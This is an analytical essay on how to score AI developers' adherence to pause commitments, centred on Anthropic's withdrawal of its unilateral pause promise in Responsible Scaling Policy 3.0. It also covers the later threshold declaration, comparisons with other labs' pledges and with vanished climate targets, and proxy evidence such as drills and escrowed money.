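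Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, divided the company's earlier promises into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against misuse for biological weapons. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

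An appendix describes when Anthropic would still hold back. It covers "highly capable" models, which could dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
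| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | Delay as needed until it matches their precautions |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when pausing would cost the most. In a cost-weighted score, Anthropic has replaced a promise from the top cost tier with ones that apply mainly when keeping them costs less. It also acknowledged that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations has arisen, so outsiders will find the promises even harder to score.

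### The case for and against the change

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise was a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It said this situation "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it withdrew the promise before the circumstances it feared arose.

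A second reason was the pressure, described by Holden Karnofsky, to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Williams and Freund accept both arguments. They think a company that won't keep a promise should admit it, because otherwise it would use the escape clause and then insist that the added risk is small.

They also describe the downsides of the change. Deploying a dangerous model in breach of a clear promise would have caused a scandal, but publishing a report that admits to high risk and then deploying the model probably wouldn't. An actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. Many people believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

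Williams and Freund were less worried about the lost pledge than they might have been, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Their doubt is a poor defence of the company's record. If well-informed readers never expected Anthropic to keep the promise, it was worth less before February than its wording suggested, and a scorer who counted it as kept would have been badly wrong.

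In April, version 3.1 stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company may stop its own work, so this adds nothing a scorer could test.

### The threshold arrives

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a financial filing on November 10, nine months after the rewrite, that it had met the most demanding threshold in its policy, based on what it expects from future models. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company can meet this threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is automating much of the research.

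The old policy had a similar threshold, so the withdrawn promise might well have been tested in 2026. This isn't certain, because the old threshold concerned what a single model could do, and Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has reached the current threshold. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company would have had the necessary safeguards in place. If it had, it could have continued without breaking the promise.

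The date is disputed too. According to Zinner, the evaluation group METR calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 in the period covered by the company's August risk report, just below the threshold of 2. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved lean towards thinking it hadn't. Nobody can measure the speed-up precisely enough to detect a difference of 0.03, but a difference that small could determine whether a $3bn promise counts as tested.

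At this threshold, the current policy requires ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic checks on the models' behaviour and externally reviewed reports, but not a pause. These commitments no longer count as untested, so a scorer should start checking whether the developer keeps them.

On November 30, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no specific incident had prompted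 the delay.

Like Anthropic's earlier pause, the delay earns no credit in an adherence score, but it should make a scorer somewhat less confident that Anthropic would have broken its old promise. The size of that change depends on how much the delay cost Anthropic, which is unclear. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. Rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated that weekend, so the rise doesn't prove that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic little.

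Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That is another expensive, untested statement, and it is too vague to enter in a breach record because it sets no threshold and outsiders can't check the company's beliefs. Amodei also argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, which roughly corresponds to a *p* well away from both 0 and 1.

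### The other pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute's July index listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Anthropic, as having "weakened or voided" pause pledges, and its reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns, so the claim is worth checking company by company.

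The text of Anthropic's policy confirms this, but OpenAI's case is different. Its 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and its safeguards remain better than the rival's. That weakens the pledge, but the promise to halt work at the Critical level remained in force, and OpenAI kept or partly kept it in August. A scorer who had treated that promise as void in July would have missed the most expensive test of a pause promise so far.

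The evidence for the other two companies is weaker. The institute urges Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". Its main recommendations to Meta don't mention pausing, and it credits Meta with publishing a more detailed framework. "Weakened or voided" covers everything from a new exception to a deleted promise, so a breach record should list each company separately, with the old wording, the new wording and the date of the change.

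### Breach, revision or missing value

A scorer could treat a withdrawn promise as broken. People rely on promises when they decide where to work, what to invest in and which laws to support, and they can't undo those decisions when the developer withdraws the promise. But if withdrawing a promise lowers a developer's score as much as breaking it, a developer that expects to break one has no reason to warn anyone. It would do better to say nothing, since the promise might never be tested.

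The opposite treatment is to accept the withdrawal as an honest revision and drop the promise from the score, because companies do learn and a policy written in 2023 may have been a mistake. But a developer could then repeatedly announce a costly promise, enjoy the praise, withdraw the promise just before it is tested and keep a score of 100%.

The third option is to treat the outcome as missing but informative, because developers are more likely to withdraw promises they would have broken. Suppose that half of all developers would keep a promise to pause. Of these, 20% withdraw it for other reasons before it is tested, compared with 60% of those that would have broken it. Out of every 100 developers, 10 that would have kept the promise withdraw it, as do 30 that would have broken it. A withdrawn promise therefore had a 25% chance of being kept, so a scorer can give it a quarter of the credit.

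The earlier table lists one tested promise for Anthropic, its limits on military use, which it kept. Adding the withdrawn pause gives three different scores.

| Treatment of the withdrawn promise | Credit | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 0 | 50% |
| Honest revision | Left out | 100% |
| Missing value | 25% | 63% |

Both promises belong in the top cost tier, so tier weights don't change these results.

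Treating the promise as a missing value gives developers the best incentives, because they score best by withdrawing promises they are sure to break and leaving in place those they are sure to keep. However, the 25% is invented, and nobody has enough cases to estimate the real figure. Until someone does, a scorer should publish the range from 50% to 100% and list the withdrawal beside it.

The amount of notice should matter as well. One possible rule is that a promise still counts for six months after the developer announces its withdrawal, and is treated as tested if its condition arises in that time. Anthropic requires itself only to publish a new policy by the day it takes effect. Under a six-month rule, its old promise would have lapsed on August 24, before the company declared the threshold met in November. But METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by July 15,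 when the old promise would still have applied, so the verdict would be "disputed".

### Climate targets that disappeared

Companies also set voluntary targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and far more of those have reached their deadlines. Jiang and colleagues (2025, *Nature Climate Change*) followed about a thousand companies whose targets ended in 2020. They found that about 60% met their targets, 9% missed them, and the targets of the other 31% "disappeared", meaning that the companies stopped reporting on them.

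The companies met about 87% of the targets that did not disappear. Counting every disappearance as a failure lowers the figure to 60%, and counting every one as a success raises it to 91%. Leaving out the targets that disappeared is therefore almost as generous to the companies as assuming they met all of them.

Announcing targets had improved companies' press coverage and environmental ratings, but Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from investors or the media when companies missed them. A company could therefore benefit from making a promise with little to lose if it broke it.

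Anthropic's withdrawal was much more visible than that, because it published the new policy with its reasons and critics responded at length. Its later announcement about the research threshold was closer to the climate pattern. Zinner found it in an amended filing, with no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. A scorer who relies on news coverage would probably miss quieter changes. Comparing successive versions of every framework, as Stelling and colleagues did, is safer.

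### Evidence that could stand in for a test

A scorer who can't observe a pause can still look for signs of whether a developer would carry one out. These signs shouldn't count as kept promises, but they can change the estimate of *p*. Suppose a precaution is twice as common among developers that would pause as among those that wouldn't. Seeing a developer take it would then raise a 50% estimate to 67%.

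The most informative sign of whether a company would keep an untested commitment is probably whether it has made a smaller sacrifice of the same kind. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's two-week halt in training both show that a company can stop valuable work and accept some loss. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Regular short waits would give outsiders many observations of something close to a pause, if an independent party could confirm them.

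An even cheaper test would be a drill in which a developer stops a large training run for a day without warning its staff, then publishes how long the shutdown took and who tried to prevent it. This would test whether the company can pause, which is necessary, but it would reveal little about whether its leaders would accept a $3bn loss.

A pause is less likely if the people who would lose most from it make the decision. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment without its executives' agreement, and it wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule their safety advisers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to protect its mission, must also approve if the argument for continuing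 relies heavily on what rivals are doing. This requirement is a real check, but it is untested because it has never blocked anything.

Progress on safety work is weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed a system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months before its own deadline. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another dated goal, a policy on how fast AI development should proceed. Better safeguards make a pause less likely to be necessary, and meeting such goals shows that a company is organised, but it doesn't show what the company would do if the safeguards weren't ready.

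Money set aside in advance would be harder to dismiss. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals. A developer could go further and place $300m with an independent trustee, who would give it away if the developer trained past a threshold without the promised safeguards. That is only a tenth of the cost of a $3bn pause, so the prospect of losing it would change the decision only if the developer was already close to stopping. But a developer would risk little by making the deposit if it was certain it would pause, and would be giving up $300m if it privately expected to carry on.
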